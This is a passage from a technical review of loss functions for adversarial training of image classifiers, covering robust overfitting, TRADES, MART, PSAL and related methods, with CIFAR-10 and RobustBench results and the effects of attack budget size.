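Cross-entropy's exponential tail cannot be sufficient to cause overfitting. In Robey and colleagues' experiments, networks trained with cross-entropy on the stronger BETA attack hardly overfitted. In Liu's table, adding random erasing to cross-entropy cut the late decline from 6.8 points to 2.0, a larger reduction than either square loss achieved without erasing. The tail is still a plausible contributor, because training never stops lowering the loss on images that the network already classifies correctly under attack.

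Another explanation concerns the maximum in the training objective. According to *PRBench* (2025), Xiao and colleagues showed that the worst-case loss is only approximately smooth, and that this non-smoothness adds a term to the bound on the gap between training and test performance. Any loss inside the maximum has this problem to some degree, so the result alone is not enough to predict which loss will overfit least.

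Wei, Guo and Wang (2025), in *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, offer a more specific account. Some features belong to several classes, as wheels belong to both cars and trucks. Early in training, a wheel detector lowers the loss because it separates cars from birds and cats, but it also raises the truck score of every car. Once the loss is small, this side effect makes it harder to reduce further, because an ordinary label sets the target probability to 1 for "car" and 0 for "truck". Training can then lower the loss by relying less on wheels, even though wheels still help the model classify new images under attack.

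To measure this, Wei and colleagues record how much each internal feature contributes to the correct class's score on attacked test images and average these contributions within each class. They then add up the positive similarities between these class averages. For ten classes, the highest possible total is 90. In a network trained on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ budget of 8, the total fell from 25.6 at the best checkpoint to 9.0 at the end of training, while robust accuracy fell from 47.8% to 42.5%. Shared features also declined with ℓ2 attacks, on other datasets and in a vision transformer. This is a correlation, so the loss of shared features could be a symptom of overfitting or a cause of it.

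Wei and colleagues support the account with a linear model of three classes. Each class has one feature of its own and shares one with each of the other two. Every active feature has mean μ and standard deviation σ, and training minimises the worst-case value of the highest wrong score minus the correct one, plus a penalty on the squared weights. Working out the minimum gives weights proportional to

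μ − 2ε for a class's own feature, and μ − σ/√π − 2ε for a shared feature

with zero in place of any negative value. If μ = 1 and σ = 0.5, training drops the shared features at a budget of about 0.36 but keeps the others up to 0.5. Wei and colleagues prove that giving shared features more weight, up to the weight of a class's own feature, would make the correct class more likely to outscore any given rival under attack.

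This model assumes unlimited data, so the harm comes from the mismatch between the loss and robust accuracy, and is not strictly overfitting. The theorem shows that a surrogate loss can discourage useful features. It does not show whether an exponential tail makes the problem worse, because the loss here is linear in the scores and has no such tail.

A similar mismatch can appear in real networks. *Lower Bounds on Cross-Entropy Loss in the Presence of Test-time Adversaries* (2021) compares trained networks with the lowest cross-entropy that any classifier could achieve on the same attacked training data. With a large enough network, adversarial training came close to that minimum, but robust error remained above its own minimum. Replacing the labels with the best possible classifier's probabilities helped reduce this excess error and, in some cases, improved test results.

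With soft labels of this kind, as with label smoothing, widening the score gap indefinitely no longer keeps lowering the loss. Wei and colleagues studied knowledge distillation, in which a second network, the teacher, supplies part of the target. A teacher can give a car some probability of being a truck, so a wheel detector, which responds to both, adds less to the loss. Their distilled networks showed no large drop in shared features between the best and final checkpoints. In the three-class model, smoothing the labels also raises the attack budget at which training drops the shared features.

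Memorisation probably contributes as well. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) classed some training images as unlearnable under attack and shuffled their labels. The network still reached nearly 100% robust accuracy on those images, and test robustness followed the same path as with correct labels, including the late decline. Shuffling the labels of an equal number of learnable images did severe damage. The network can evidently fit the unlearnable images without learning anything that carries over to new ones. A loss that gives less weight to such images should slow this memorisation, which is consistent with the milder decline under Liu's bounded square loss.

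The attack budget affects how much accuracy a network has to lose. Wei and colleagues found little robust overfitting at a budget of 2 and more as the budget rose to 8. The decline from the best accuracy then shrank, from 5.3 points at a budget of 8 to 4.6 at 12 and 3.2 at 16. They conclude that large budgets weaken robust overfitting because networks learn fewer shared features in the first place. But the best accuracy also fell, from 47.8% to 38.7% and 31.3%, so the decline was between 10% and 12% of the best accuracy at all three budgets.

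### The missing comparison

A literature search that included papers from 2025 and 2026 found no direct comparison of the exponential loss with cross-entropy under adversarial training at matched budgets, though one may exist. The robust boosting experiments use the exponential loss but don't compare it with another loss under the same training method, and the comp-sum study compares the two losses only without an attack.

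The easiest test would run Andriushchenko and Hein's exact method for boosted stumps with the exponential loss and again with the logistic loss, keeping the data, the budget and the choice of splits the same. Because the method is exact, a weak attack could not distort the result. The test should include runs without the tight limits on scores and runs with a known share of flipped labels. If the exponential loss does worse because of the weight it puts on hopeless examples, its disadvantage should grow with the share of flipped labels.

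Every loss in the comp-sum family increases with the same sum u, so for a given network they all have the same worst-case image. One attack can therefore serve every loss, and τ changes only the weight update. A useful experiment would apply the losses to attacked images at τ = 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2, and repeat the whole series at ℓ∞ budgets from 2 to 16. Each loss would need its own learning rate and schedule at each budget, since Liu's results show that a shared schedule can easily reverse a ranking.

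The evaluation would need the same safeguards as for any new training loss. In Mao and colleagues' experiments, AutoAttack scores typically varied by 0.1 to 0.2 points between runs, so a few repetitions should be enough to detect a half-point difference. If cross-entropy's lead over the sum-exponential loss widened as the attack budget grew, the pull on misclassified images would be the likely cause. If careful tuning removed the lead at every budget, the 5-point gap in clean training would be weak evidence about robustness.

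## Losses that separate accuracy from stability

Each loss so far uses a single term to encourage predictions that are correct and that an attack cannot change. TRADES, the baseline mentioned earlier, uses a separate term for each aim and balances them with an adjustable weight. Most later losses for robust image networks are variations on it.

### Clean error plus boundary error

Robust error has two parts:

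robust error = clean error + boundary error

where boundary error is the share of examples that are correctly classified but within ε of the boundary. In the earlier four-point example, with a budget of 0.5, D makes up the clean error and C the boundary error against the ℓ2 attacker. Against the ℓ∞ attacker, the boundary error also includes B.

Zhang and colleagues replaced each part with a surrogate. For clean error they used an ordinary loss, φ(y·f(x)). For boundary error, they observed that if x is within ε of the boundary, the attacker can reach some x′ where the score is zero or has the opposite sign, so f(x)·f(x′) ≤ 0. If φ decreases and φ(0) is at least 1, then φ(f(x)·f(x′)/λ) is at least 1 for any positive λ. Its worst-case average is therefore an upper bound on boundary error. Adding the two surrogates gives the TRADES objective:

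average of [ φ(y·f(x)) + max over x′ of φ(f(x)·f(x′)/λ) ]

The second term compares the classifier's output under attack with its output on the clean input, without using the label, so it rewards stability whether or not the output is correct. With the exponential loss and λ = 1, the second term for point D, which the classifier mislabels, is 2.7 under the ℓ2 attack. Moving D further into the wrong class would reduce this term.

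The theorem behind this objective bounds the difference between a classifier's robust error and the lowest possible clean error. It does not show that minimising the objective also minimises robust error. Zhang and colleagues tested how tight the bound is on handwritten 1s and 3s, at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1. The bound exceeded the actual difference by 0.6 to 0.7 percentage points, which they describe as very small. But robust error was only about 0.6%, so the bound was roughly twice the actual difference.

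For several classes, the usual form is

cross-entropy on the clean image + β · max over x′ of KL(p(x) ‖ p(x′))

where p(x) is the vector of class probabilities and β replaces 1/λ. The KL (Kullback-Leibler) divergence, Σ pₖ ln(pₖ/qₖ), is zero when two sets of probabilities are equal and grows as they move apart. The training attack maximises this divergence instead of the loss on the label. Since the divergence has zero gradient at the clean image, the attack starts from a slightly noisy copy.

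### What the weight does

Suppose two classes are equally common and training must choose among three classifiers. The sharp one gives the correct class a probability of 0.95 on every clean image, but an attack can lower this to 0.10. The stable one gives its chosen class a probability of 0.80, which an attack can lower only to 0.70, but it chooses the wrong class for a fifth of the images. The constant one gives both classes a probability of 0.50 on every image and always chooses the same class.

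| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Clean cross-entropy | KL under attack | Total, β = 0.1 | Total, β = 1 | Total, β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp | 100% | 0% | 0.05 | 1.99 | **0.25** | 2.05 | 19.99 |
| Stable | 80% | 80% | 0.50 | 0.03 | 0.50 | **0.53** | 0.76 |
| Constant | 50% | 50% | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 | **0.69** |

The sharp classifier has the lowest total loss when β is below about 0.23, and the constant classifier has the lowest when β is above about 7.5. Setting β too high therefore produces useless stability, because the predictions no longer depend on the image.

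The same shift happens more gradually in real networks. Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.031, about 8 on the 0-to-255 scale. As β rose from 0.1 to 1 to 5, clean accuracy fell from 91.3% to 87.0% to 81.7%, while accuracy under 20 steps of PGD rose from 26.5% to 44.7% to 50.6%. In *Lower Difficulty and Better Robustness*, Wu, Gao and colleagues (2022) found that accuracy under AutoAttack stopped improving at weights above 9, while clean accuracy kept falling.

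Wu and colleagues also explain why TRADES needs a weight well above 1. With two classes and a weight β of 1, its loss on a pair of clean and attacked images is never higher than the plain adversarial cross-entropy if the attack lowers the probability of the correct class. If that probability falls from 0.8 to 0.3, the plain loss is 1.20 and the TRADES loss is 0.76. They argue that splitting the loss makes it easier to optimise, which allows a larger weight.

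### How much of the gain comes from the loss

Zhang and colleagues reported that the larger WideResNet-34-10, trained with β = 6, reached 56.6% accuracy under PGD, against 47.0% for Mądry and colleagues' network. Under AutoAttack, a stronger attack, the public leaderboard RobustBench lists 53.08% and 44.04%. The lead is still about nine points, but the two networks differ in more than their loss, so the loss may not explain all of it.

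*Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* points out that early stopping can match the gains from almost all earlier improvements, including TRADES. It also lists differences in settings that researchers rarely controlled for. For example, the TRADES code used a weight decay of 0.0002, while a later implementation of plain adversarial training used 0.0005.

A comparison under one schedule appears in Ye, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *ExGrad*. They trained a WideResNet-28-4 on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8:

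| Training | Clean accuracy | PGD, 20 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 83.00% | 53.41% | 49.12% |
| TRADES, β = 3 | 84.94% | 50.23% | 47.51% |
| TRADES, β = 6 | 84.21% | 52.33% | 49.53% |
| TRADES, β = 9 | 82.40% | 53.12% | 49.88% |

At β = 6, TRADES gains 0.4 points under AutoAttack and 1.2 points of clean accuracy over plain adversarial training. Under PGD alone, it would have ranked below plain adversarial training at every value of β. With the same schedule, plain adversarial training of a WideResNet-34-10 reached 51.84% under AutoAttack, so better training settings probably account for most of the original nine-point gain.

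### MART and misclassified images

The stability term is the same whether or not the network classifies the unperturbed image correctly. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness Requires Revisiting Misclassified Examples*, Wang, Zou and colleagues (2020) tested whether the two cases should be handled differently. They trained a small network on CIFAR-10, then retrained it with changes to the 13% of training images it had misclassified without an attack. Leaving those images unperturbed during training reduced robust accuracy drastically, while doing the same to an equal number of correctly classified images had only a slight effect. Using a weak one-step attack on the misclassified images made almost no difference, but adding a KL term to their loss helped considerably.

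This seems to contradict Lee and colleagues, who improved robustness by removing the hardest training images. The two results could both hold if training on an unperturbed hard image still leads the network to use fragile features, while removing the image does not.

MART, the resulting method, minimises

−ln p_y(x′) − ln(1 − highest wrong probability at x′) + β · (1 − p_y(x)) · KL(p(x) ‖ p(x′))

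where x′ comes from an ordinary PGD attack on cross-entropy. The factor 1 − p_y(x) gives the stability term eight times as much weight on an image whose correct class has a clean probability of 0.2 as on one where it has 0.9. The second logarithm is a margin term. With two classes it merely repeats the cross-entropy. With more classes, it penalises wrong probability more when one rival holds most of it: if the correct class has 0.4, the term is 0.69 when the others have 0.5 and 0.1, and 0.36 when they have 0.3 each.

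Unlike TRADES, MART computes the label loss on the attacked image. When Wang, Zou and colleagues computed it on the clean image instead, the network overfitted severely late in training. Replacing MART's margin-boosted loss with plain cross-entropy also lowered robustness.

On a WideResNet-34-10 at a budget of 8, MART's best checkpoint reached 58.56% under 20 steps of PGD, compared with 56.40% for TRADES and 52.68% for plain training. AutoAttack reverses a related comparison. Wang, Zou and colleagues also trained a WideResNet-28-10 with 500,000 extra unlabelled images and compared it with robust self-training, a method by Carmon and colleagues that uses the TRADES loss on the same amount of extra data:

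| Loss, with 500,000 extra images | PGD, as reported in the MART paper | AutoAttack, RobustBench |
|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 63.10% | 59.53% |
| MART | 65.04% | 56.29% |

According to the code released by Wang, Zou and colleagues, the public WideResNet-28-10 is the one trained with the extra images. Its clean accuracy on RobustBench is about a point higher than in the paper, so it may not be exactly the same checkpoint. A difference in checkpoints cannot explain why a lead of 1.9 points became a deficit of 3.2. Wu and colleagues likewise group MART with the reweighting methods that do well against PGD but tend to do poorly against AutoAttack.

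### PSAL and its guarantee

Awasthi, Mao and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretically Grounded Loss Functions and Algorithms for Adversarial Robustness*, started from the worst-case loss instead of from the two kinds of error. If φ changes by at most ν for each unit of score margin, then

worst-case loss ≤ φ(clean margin) + ν · (clean margin − worst margin)

The right-hand side is again a clean term plus a stability term, but this stability term measures how far the attack moves the margin, which depends on the label. The multi-class method, PSAL (principled smooth adversarial loss), sums φ over the gaps between the correct score and each wrong one, and penalises the squared length of the change in those gaps under attack.

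TRADES can provably fail even when a linear classifier with zero robust error exists. In an illustration constructed for this report, 99% of examples lie at (1, 0) and 1% at (−0.5, 0.8), all labelled +1. The ℓ2 budget is 0.1 and the weight vector has length 1. A vector at 60 degrees to the first axis gives score margins of 0.50 and 0.44, so it classifies both groups correctly under any attack within the budget. TRADES with the logistic loss instead yields a vector very close to the first axis, whatever the value of λ. This vector raises the scores of the large group but misclassifies the small group, and attacks within the budget do not change those wrong predictions.

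On the two-group example, PSAL with a ramp loss of width 0.4 avoids the mistake TRADES makes, because the ramp loss stops decreasing once the margin exceeds 0.4. The separate stability term doesn't contribute, since it is the same for every weight vector of length 1. The networks in the experiments instead used convex upper bounds on the ramp: a logistic loss on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, and an exponential loss on CIFAR-100. With the logistic loss at the scale used for CIFAR-10, PSAL makes the same mistake as TRADES on the two-group example. The general guarantee still holds for such losses, but it compares the PSAL loss with the minimum of a different, ramp-like loss, and PSAL may be unable to reach that minimum.

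At an ℓ∞ budget of 8, without extra data, the results against a well-tuned TRADES baseline were:

| Dataset and network | Gain in clean accuracy | Gain under 40 steps of PGD | Gain under AutoAttack | PSAL's AutoAttack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-70-16 | 1.3 | 1.1 | 0.4 | 57.46% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | 1.7 | 1.2 | 0.5 | 55.66% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-70-16 | 1.7 | 2.7 | 0.7 | 30.63% |
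| SVHN, WideResNet-34-20 | 1.3 | 2.1 | 0.2 | 58.08% |

The gains remain under AutoAttack but are well under half as large as under PGD. The main benefit is in clean accuracy. The CIFAR-100 row shows that an exponential loss on clean margins can work in a large robust network, but Awasthi and colleagues give no logistic result on that dataset for comparison.

### Squared distance in place of KL

Other researchers kept the structure of TRADES and changed the measure of distance between predictions. In *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022) argued that the standard objective has the wrong target. Suppose the true probability of a class is 0.9 at x and 0.5 at a nearby x′. Plain adversarial training pushes the prediction at x′ towards 0.9, so even a classifier that predicts the true probabilities exactly has a positive loss, here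 0.37. Pang and colleagues proposed a self-consistent robust error, SCORE, which compares the prediction at x′ with the true probability at x′.

Nobody knows the true probabilities for real images, so training cannot minimise SCORE directly. If the comparison uses a true distance, however, the triangle inequality gives

|standard worst-case distance − C| ≤ SCORE ≤ standard worst-case distance + C

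where C measures how much the true probabilities vary within the attack budget. Lowering the standard objective therefore lowers a bound on SCORE at first. Once the objective falls below C, further progress forces SCORE up again. In a one-dimensional simulation with C at about 0.12, SCORE began to rise at almost exactly that point, which offers another possible explanation for robust overfitting.

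KL is not a distance in this sense, and training with plain distances worked poorly. Pang, Lin and colleagues therefore chose squared distance, ‖p − q‖², for which a similar bound holds. Squared distance also limits the influence of examples the model has little chance of getting right. If the model predicts 0.9 on the clean input and an attack lowers this to 0.01, KL is 3.8 and the squared distance is 1.6. Lowering the prediction further to 0.001 raises KL to 5.9, but the squared distance stays at about 1.6.

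RobustBench allows a rough comparison with networks from *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (2021), which have the same designs and also used a million synthetic images. All figures are for an ℓ∞ budget of 8, and the robust accuracies are the lowest that any attack has established:

| Dataset and network | Clean accuracy, 2021 paper | Clean accuracy, squared distance | Robust accuracy, 2021 paper | Robust accuracy, squared distance |
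|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | 87.33% | 88.61% | 60.73% | 61.04% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-70-16 | 88.54% | 89.01% | 64.20% | 63.35% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-28-10 | 62.41% | 63.66% | 32.06% | 31.08% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-70-16 | 63.56% | 65.56% | 34.64% | 33.05% |

Clean accuracy is higher in every row, but robust accuracy is lower in three of the four. The training recipes differ in other ways, so these figures cannot isolate the effect of the loss function. They suggest that squared distance trades robust accuracy for clean accuracy at least as much as it removes the trade-off between them.

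### What the KL term contains

Cui, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *Decoupled Kullback-Leibler Divergence Loss*, showed that KL already contains a squared distance. Let a be the class scores for the clean image and b those for the attacked one. The gradient of KL(p ‖ q) with respect to a is the same as that of

¼ Σⱼₖ pⱼpₖ [(aⱼ − aₖ) − (bⱼ − bₖ)]²

with the weights pⱼpₖ held fixed. The gradient with respect to b is that of cross-entropy with p as a soft label. One part therefore matches the gaps between scores, and the other matches the attacked probabilities to the clean ones. With two classes, the weight on the squared part is 0.25 for an even prediction and only 0.01 for a 99% confident one.

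The squared part of the loss affects training only through the clean prediction, while the other part acts through the adversarial prediction. The squared part therefore has no effect if training holds the clean prediction fixed, as knowledge distillation does with a teacher's prediction. Cui and colleagues changed the loss so that the squared part also acts through the adversarial prediction. They also used information averaged over each class to make the weights in that part depend less on single images.

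The best test on RobustBench compares their networks with those of *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023), which have the same design and use the same number of synthetic images. Their networks are more accurate under AutoAttack, but only slightly. On CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8, the accuracy of a WideResNet-28-10 with 20 million synthetic images rose from 67.31% to 67.73% under AutoAttack, while clean accuracy fell by 0.3 points. On CIFAR-100, accuracy under AutoAttack again rose by about 0.4 points, and clean accuracy rose by 1.3 points.

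### Two methods from 2026

In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) propose RAAT, which changes which images receive the full attack. In tests with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, they singled out correctly classified images whose predicted class could be changed by a perturbation of one tenth of the budget. Weakening or removing the training attack on these images barely affected robust accuracy, and a suitable small perturbation improved clean accuracy. Weakening the attack on the remaining images did serious harm. This is further evidence against methods such as GAIRAT, which put extra weight on images near the boundary.

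RAAT therefore gives those images a smaller, fixed attack. It also adds a consistency term built from two augmented versions of an image, x₁ and x₂, and their attacked versions, x₁′ and x₂′:

loss( f(μx₁′ + (1 − μ)x₂′), μf(x₁) + (1 − μ)f(x₂) )

TRADES trains a model to make the same prediction at the clean and attacked points, whereas this term trains it to change its predictions steadily between points. Wang, Ye and colleagues report a better balance of accuracy and robustness than four standard methods and 14 more recent ones, on three datasets at a default attack budget of 8. RAAT was not on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 lists as of April 2026.

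ExGrad replaces the fixed weight between loss terms with coefficients chosen for each batch. It first computes three gradients: one from clean images, one from attacked images, and one from attacked images after a small worst-case change to the network's weights. Adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) uses the third gradient. ExGrad takes a small trial step along each gradient, measures how the score margins on attacked images change, and undoes the step. It then chooses the coefficients that minimise the predicted logistic loss of those margins, after rescaling. The coefficients must add up to 1, and their ℓ2 norm must not exceed a radius R.

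The clean gradient's coefficient soon becomes negative in almost every batch during training. Its lower bound is −0.12 at R = 0.8 and −0.53 at R = 1.2. TRADES, by contrast, adds a clean loss. Even with the negative coefficient, the complete update usually reduces the clean loss, because the other two gradients point partly in the same direction as the clean gradient.

| Network, CIFAR-10, budget 8 | Training | Clean accuracy | PGD, 20 steps | AutoAttack |
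|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-4 | AWP | 82.62% | 56.48% | 51.07% |
| WideResNet-28-4 | ExGrad, R = 0.8 | 83.75% | 56.51% | 51.25% |
| WideResNet-28-4 | ExGrad, R = 1.2 | 79.77% | 59.23% | 49.96% |
| WideResNet-34-10 | AWP | 86.13% | 58.52% | 53.51% |
| WideResNet-34-10 | ExGrad, R = 0.8 | 85.30% | 58.97% | 53.98% |
| WideResNet-34-10 | ExGrad, R = 1.0 | 84.58% | 61.77% | 52.65% |

At the larger radii, accuracy rises by about three points under PGD but falls by about one point under AutoAttack. At R = 0.8, the AutoAttack gains on CIFAR-10 are 0.2 and 0.5 points, which is comparable to the variation between runs. The result on CIFAR-100 is more convincing, with gains of 1.75 points under AutoAttack and 3.84 points in clean accuracy.

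### What moves the benchmark

As of April 2026, the CIFAR-10 leader on RobustBench at an ℓ∞ budget of 8 was a WideResNet-94-16 from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024). It had 93.68% clean and 73.71% robust accuracy after training with 300 million synthetic images. The CIFAR-100 leader, from the 2023 diffusion paper, had 75.22% clean and 42.66% robust accuracy. Both networks were trained with the 2019 TRADES loss, although it lacks the guarantees described above.

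MeanSparse, which adds an operation to the top-ranked network after training, ranked second on CIFAR-10. Its accuracy was 75.28% under AutoAttack, but an attack adapted to the added operation reduced this to 73.10%, below the original network's accuracy.

Pairs of networks that differ mainly in one respect give a rough idea of what each change is worth on CIFAR-10:

| Change | Network and data | Robust accuracy | Gain |
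|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES to PSAL | WideResNet-70-16, no extra data | 57.05% → 57.46% | 0.4 |
| KL to improved decoupled KL | WideResNet-28-10, 20 million synthetic images | 67.31% → 67.73% | 0.4 |
| Averaging the weights over training | WideResNet-34-R, extra data | 61.56% → 62.54% | 1.0 |
| WideResNet-28-10 to 70-16 | no extra data | 55.19% → 57.05% | 1.9 |
| WideResNet-28-10 to 70-16 | 100 million synthetic images | 63.38% → 66.10% | 2.7 |
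| 1 million synthetic images to 20 million from a better generator | WideResNet-28-10 | 60.73% → 67.31% | 6.6 |
| Adding extra data | WideResNet-70-16 | 57.14% → 65.87% | 8.7 |

Extra data has improved results roughly 15 to 20 times as much as a better loss, and a larger network about five times as much. Even weight averaging, which only requires keeping a running average of the network's weights, helped more than either change of loss. The pairs with synthetic images may also differ in their training recipes, but no plausible correction would eliminate differences this large. All of these comparisons use an attack budget of 8, so they don't show whether the loss matters more when the attacker can make larger changes.

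## Budget size in deep networks

Deep networks, unlike linear classifiers, have no exact formula for the worst attack. The worst change to an image can be completely different for two networks with nearly identical weights, and a larger budget lets it differ more. Training at a large budget is therefore hard under any loss. Budgets below are in the ℓ∞ norm on the 0-to-255 pixel scale unless stated otherwise.

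### A rougher loss surface

*On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training* (Liu, Salzmann and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with a model that has one weight θ, one input x = 1 and the loss ln(1 + e^(θx)). Without an attack, training pushes θ below zero. An attacker who can move x by up to ε chooses 1 + ε when θ is positive and 1 − ε when it is negative, so the slope of the worst-case loss jumps from (1 − ε)/2 to (1 + ε)/2 at θ = 0. With ε = 0.6, it jumps from 0.2 to 0.8, and lowering θ past zero still lowers the loss. With ε = 1.2, it jumps from −0.1 to 1.1, so the minimum is at θ = 0, where the model ignores its input.

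For general models, they prove that the gradients at two settings of the weights differ by at most

A‖θ₁ − θ₂‖ + 2εB

where A and B limit how fast the gradient changes with the weights and with the input. The second term does not shrink as the two settings approach each other, so the gradient can jump, and the largest possible jump grows with ε. This is only an upper bound, so it does not prove that the jumps are large in practice.

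Liu, Salzmann and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at budgets of 0, 2, 4 and 8, and the results fit the theory. In the first 2,000 updates, larger budgets gave smaller gradients, the weights stayed closer to their starting values and robust training error fell more slowly. In the last 2,000 updates, the gradient was almost zero without an attack, but larger budgets gave larger gradients, which kept the weights from settling. Larger budgets also led to sharper minima, around which the loss curved more steeply. Sharpness alone doesn't show that a network will do worse on new images, because rescaling the weights of a ReLU network can change it. When the researchers moved the weights along the most curved direction, the attacks on the training images changed dramatically, which supports their explanation.

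### Collapse to constant predictions

At a large enough budget, a network may fail to learn. *MMA Training* (Ding, Sharma and colleagues, 2018) reports that a CIFAR-10 network trained at a budget of 24 reached 10.9% clean accuracy, barely better than guessing. Raising the budget steadily from 0 to 24 over 50 epochs instead gave 58.4%.

Dead units, which are ReLU units that output zero for every image, are one possible cause. They are immune to attack, so adversarial training tends to favour them. If every unit in a layer dies, the later layers receive the same input for every image and the earlier layers receive no gradient. Liu, Salzmann and colleagues report that this usually happens in narrow networks at large budgets.

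The result looks like the collapse of a linear classifier to w = 0, but the cause can be different. In the linear case, w = 0 minimises the worst-case loss, so a different starting point would not help. For networks it can, as *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Large Perturbations* (Shaeiri, Nobahari and Rohban, 2020) showed. On MNIST, with pixels between 0 and 1, training from random weights failed to reduce the loss at budgets above about 0.35. Starting from a network already trained at 0.3, five epochs at 0.4 gave 90% accuracy under PGD at 0.4, compared with 15% for a network trained only at 0.3. A low-loss solution therefore existed that training from random weights did not reach.

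On CIFAR-10, moving a trained network from a budget of 8 to 16 raised accuracy under PGD at 16 from 18% to 32%, but lowered clean accuracy from 87% to 75%. Moving it to 32 gave 16% accuracy under PGD at 32 and 33% clean accuracy.

A network that avoids collapse may still not be usefully robust at the full budget. At a test budget of 24, Ding and colleagues' rescued network had 9.66% accuracy and the collapsed one had 9.69%. The rescued network was better only at smaller budgets, such as 8, where its accuracy was 41.1% and the collapsed network's was 10.3%.

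### Raising the budget gradually

Liu, Salzmann and colleagues propose a similar warm-up, in which the budget rises from zero to its target along a straight line or a cosine curve and then stays there. In a second version, they restart the learning rate and the budget twice during training, save a network at the end of each period and combine the three networks' predictions. The table compares a constant budget with the straight-line schedule. Each robust accuracy is the lowest across their five attacks.

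| Network and budget | Clean, constant | Clean, gradual | Robust, constant | Robust, gradual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet on MNIST, 0.4 on a 0-to-1 scale | 98.44% | 98.94% | 80.42% | 82.95% |
| VGG on CIFAR-10, 8 | 71.75% | 76.44% | 41.35% | 41.61% |
| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, 8 | 81.38% | 81.45% | 42.74% | 44.31% |
| Three combined ResNet-18s, 8 | 79.00% | 79.74% | 49.02% | 49.32% |

The warm-up helps, but most of the gain in the last row comes from restarting and combining networks, which adds 6.3 points even at a constant budget. The single networks were taken at the end of training, so early stopping might have removed some of the ResNet-18's 1.6-point gain. On MNIST, the warm-up also made training work over a wider range of learning rates, but warming up the learning rate did not.

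### Weak training attacks at large budgets

Training can also appear to succeed at a budget where success is impossible. With pixels between 0 and 1, an attacker with a budget of 0.5 can turn every image into the same uniform grey, so no classifier can do much better than guessing. Yet a network that Shaeiri and colleagues trained at this budget kept 80% accuracy under the attack used in training. An attack with more, smaller steps reduced this to 30%, and one that followed the gradient itself instead of its signs reduced it to between 14% and 20%. These stronger attacks had no significant effect on their network trained at 0.4.

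Single-step training can suffer an extreme form of this problem, called catastrophic overfitting. It saves time by attacking each image with one gradient step, but the network can suddenly learn to resist that step while remaining vulnerable to PGD. A larger budget makes this more likely because a gradient describes the loss only near the point where the attacker computes it.

Gowal, Qin and colleagues found in *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) that the loss used in the training attack also matters. They trained networks at a budget of 8 with ten-step attacks. Using cross-entropy in the training attack gave 53.9% accuracy under 40 steps of PGD and 50.8% under a stronger set of attacks. Using the Carlini-Wagner loss gave 54.7% and 48.8%, so PGD overstated robustness by almost twice as much. Because these experiments used multi-step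 attacks at one budget, they don't show which loss best prevents catastrophic overfitting in single-step training.

### Taking the loss at the boundary

A fixed budget may be too large for one image and too small for another. Suppose an image has an input margin of 2 and the training attack moves it by 8, into the wrong class's region. An update can reduce the wrong class's lead at the attacked image without moving the boundary away from the original image, and may even move the boundary closer. If the input margin is 12, the attacked image is still on the correct side, and lowering the loss there raises a lower bound on the margin. Ding and colleagues prove that training with a fixed budget raises a lower bound on the input margin when the budget is smaller than the margin, and an upper bound when it is larger.

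Their alternative, max-margin adversarial (MMA) training, takes the loss at the shortest successful perturbation, the smallest change that brings the image to the decision boundary. The score margin at that point is zero. An update that makes it positive puts the point on the correct side, so the boundary must have moved outwards. For a small update,

change in input margin ≈ (change in score margin at the boundary point) / ‖∇ₓm‖*

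where ‖∇ₓm‖* is the dual norm of the score margin's gradient at that point. In the earlier example with f(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂, point B is 0.6 from the boundary in the ℓ2 norm. Adding 0.5 to every score raises the score margin at the nearest boundary point from 0 to 0.5. The gradient has length 5, so the input margin grows by 0.1, to 0.7.

For each correctly classified image, the algorithm runs PGD and then searches along the attack direction for the decision boundary. If the distance from the image to the boundary is below a cap, d_max, training lowers the cross-entropy at the boundary point. It also lowers the cross-entropy on all clean images, including misclassified ones, which the algorithm does not attack.

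This design removes most of the difference between losses in the boundary term. The score margin is zero at every boundary point, so any loss that depends only on the score margin has the same slope at all of them. The exponential and logistic losses would therefore each weight these images equally, and their tails would have no effect.

Ding and colleagues tested their CIFAR-10 networks with many PGD attacks, including attacks copied from other networks:

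| Training | Clean | Test budget 4 | Test budget 8 | Test budget 16 | Test budget 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed budget 8 | 85.14% | 67.73% | 46.47% | 12.33% | 1.56% |
| Fixed budget 16 | 68.86% | 57.99% | 46.09% | 22.73% | 7.01% |
| MMA, d_max = 12 | 88.59% | 67.96% | 43.42% | 11.45% | 1.43% |
| MMA, d_max = 32 | 84.36% | 64.82% | 47.18% | 18.91% | 4.77% |
| TRADES, downloaded network | 84.92% | 70.96% | 52.92% | 18.23% | 3.57% |

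MMA is much less sensitive to its cap than fixed-budget training is to its budget. Raising the cap from 12 to 32 lowered clean accuracy by 4 points, while raising the fixed budget from 8 to 16 lowered it by 16 points. In a separate ℓ2 experiment, 37.8% of training images were within 0.05 of the boundary after fixed-budget training, compared with 20.4% after MMA training.

A later test was much less favourable to MMA. In *Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness*, Xu, Sun and colleagues (2023) trained networks of the same design with several methods and attacked them with AutoAttack. At a budget of 8, MMA had 44.0% accuracy and plain adversarial training had 53.2%. MMA was also less accurate at test budgets of 2, 4, 12 and 16.

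### An exponential loss on the input margin

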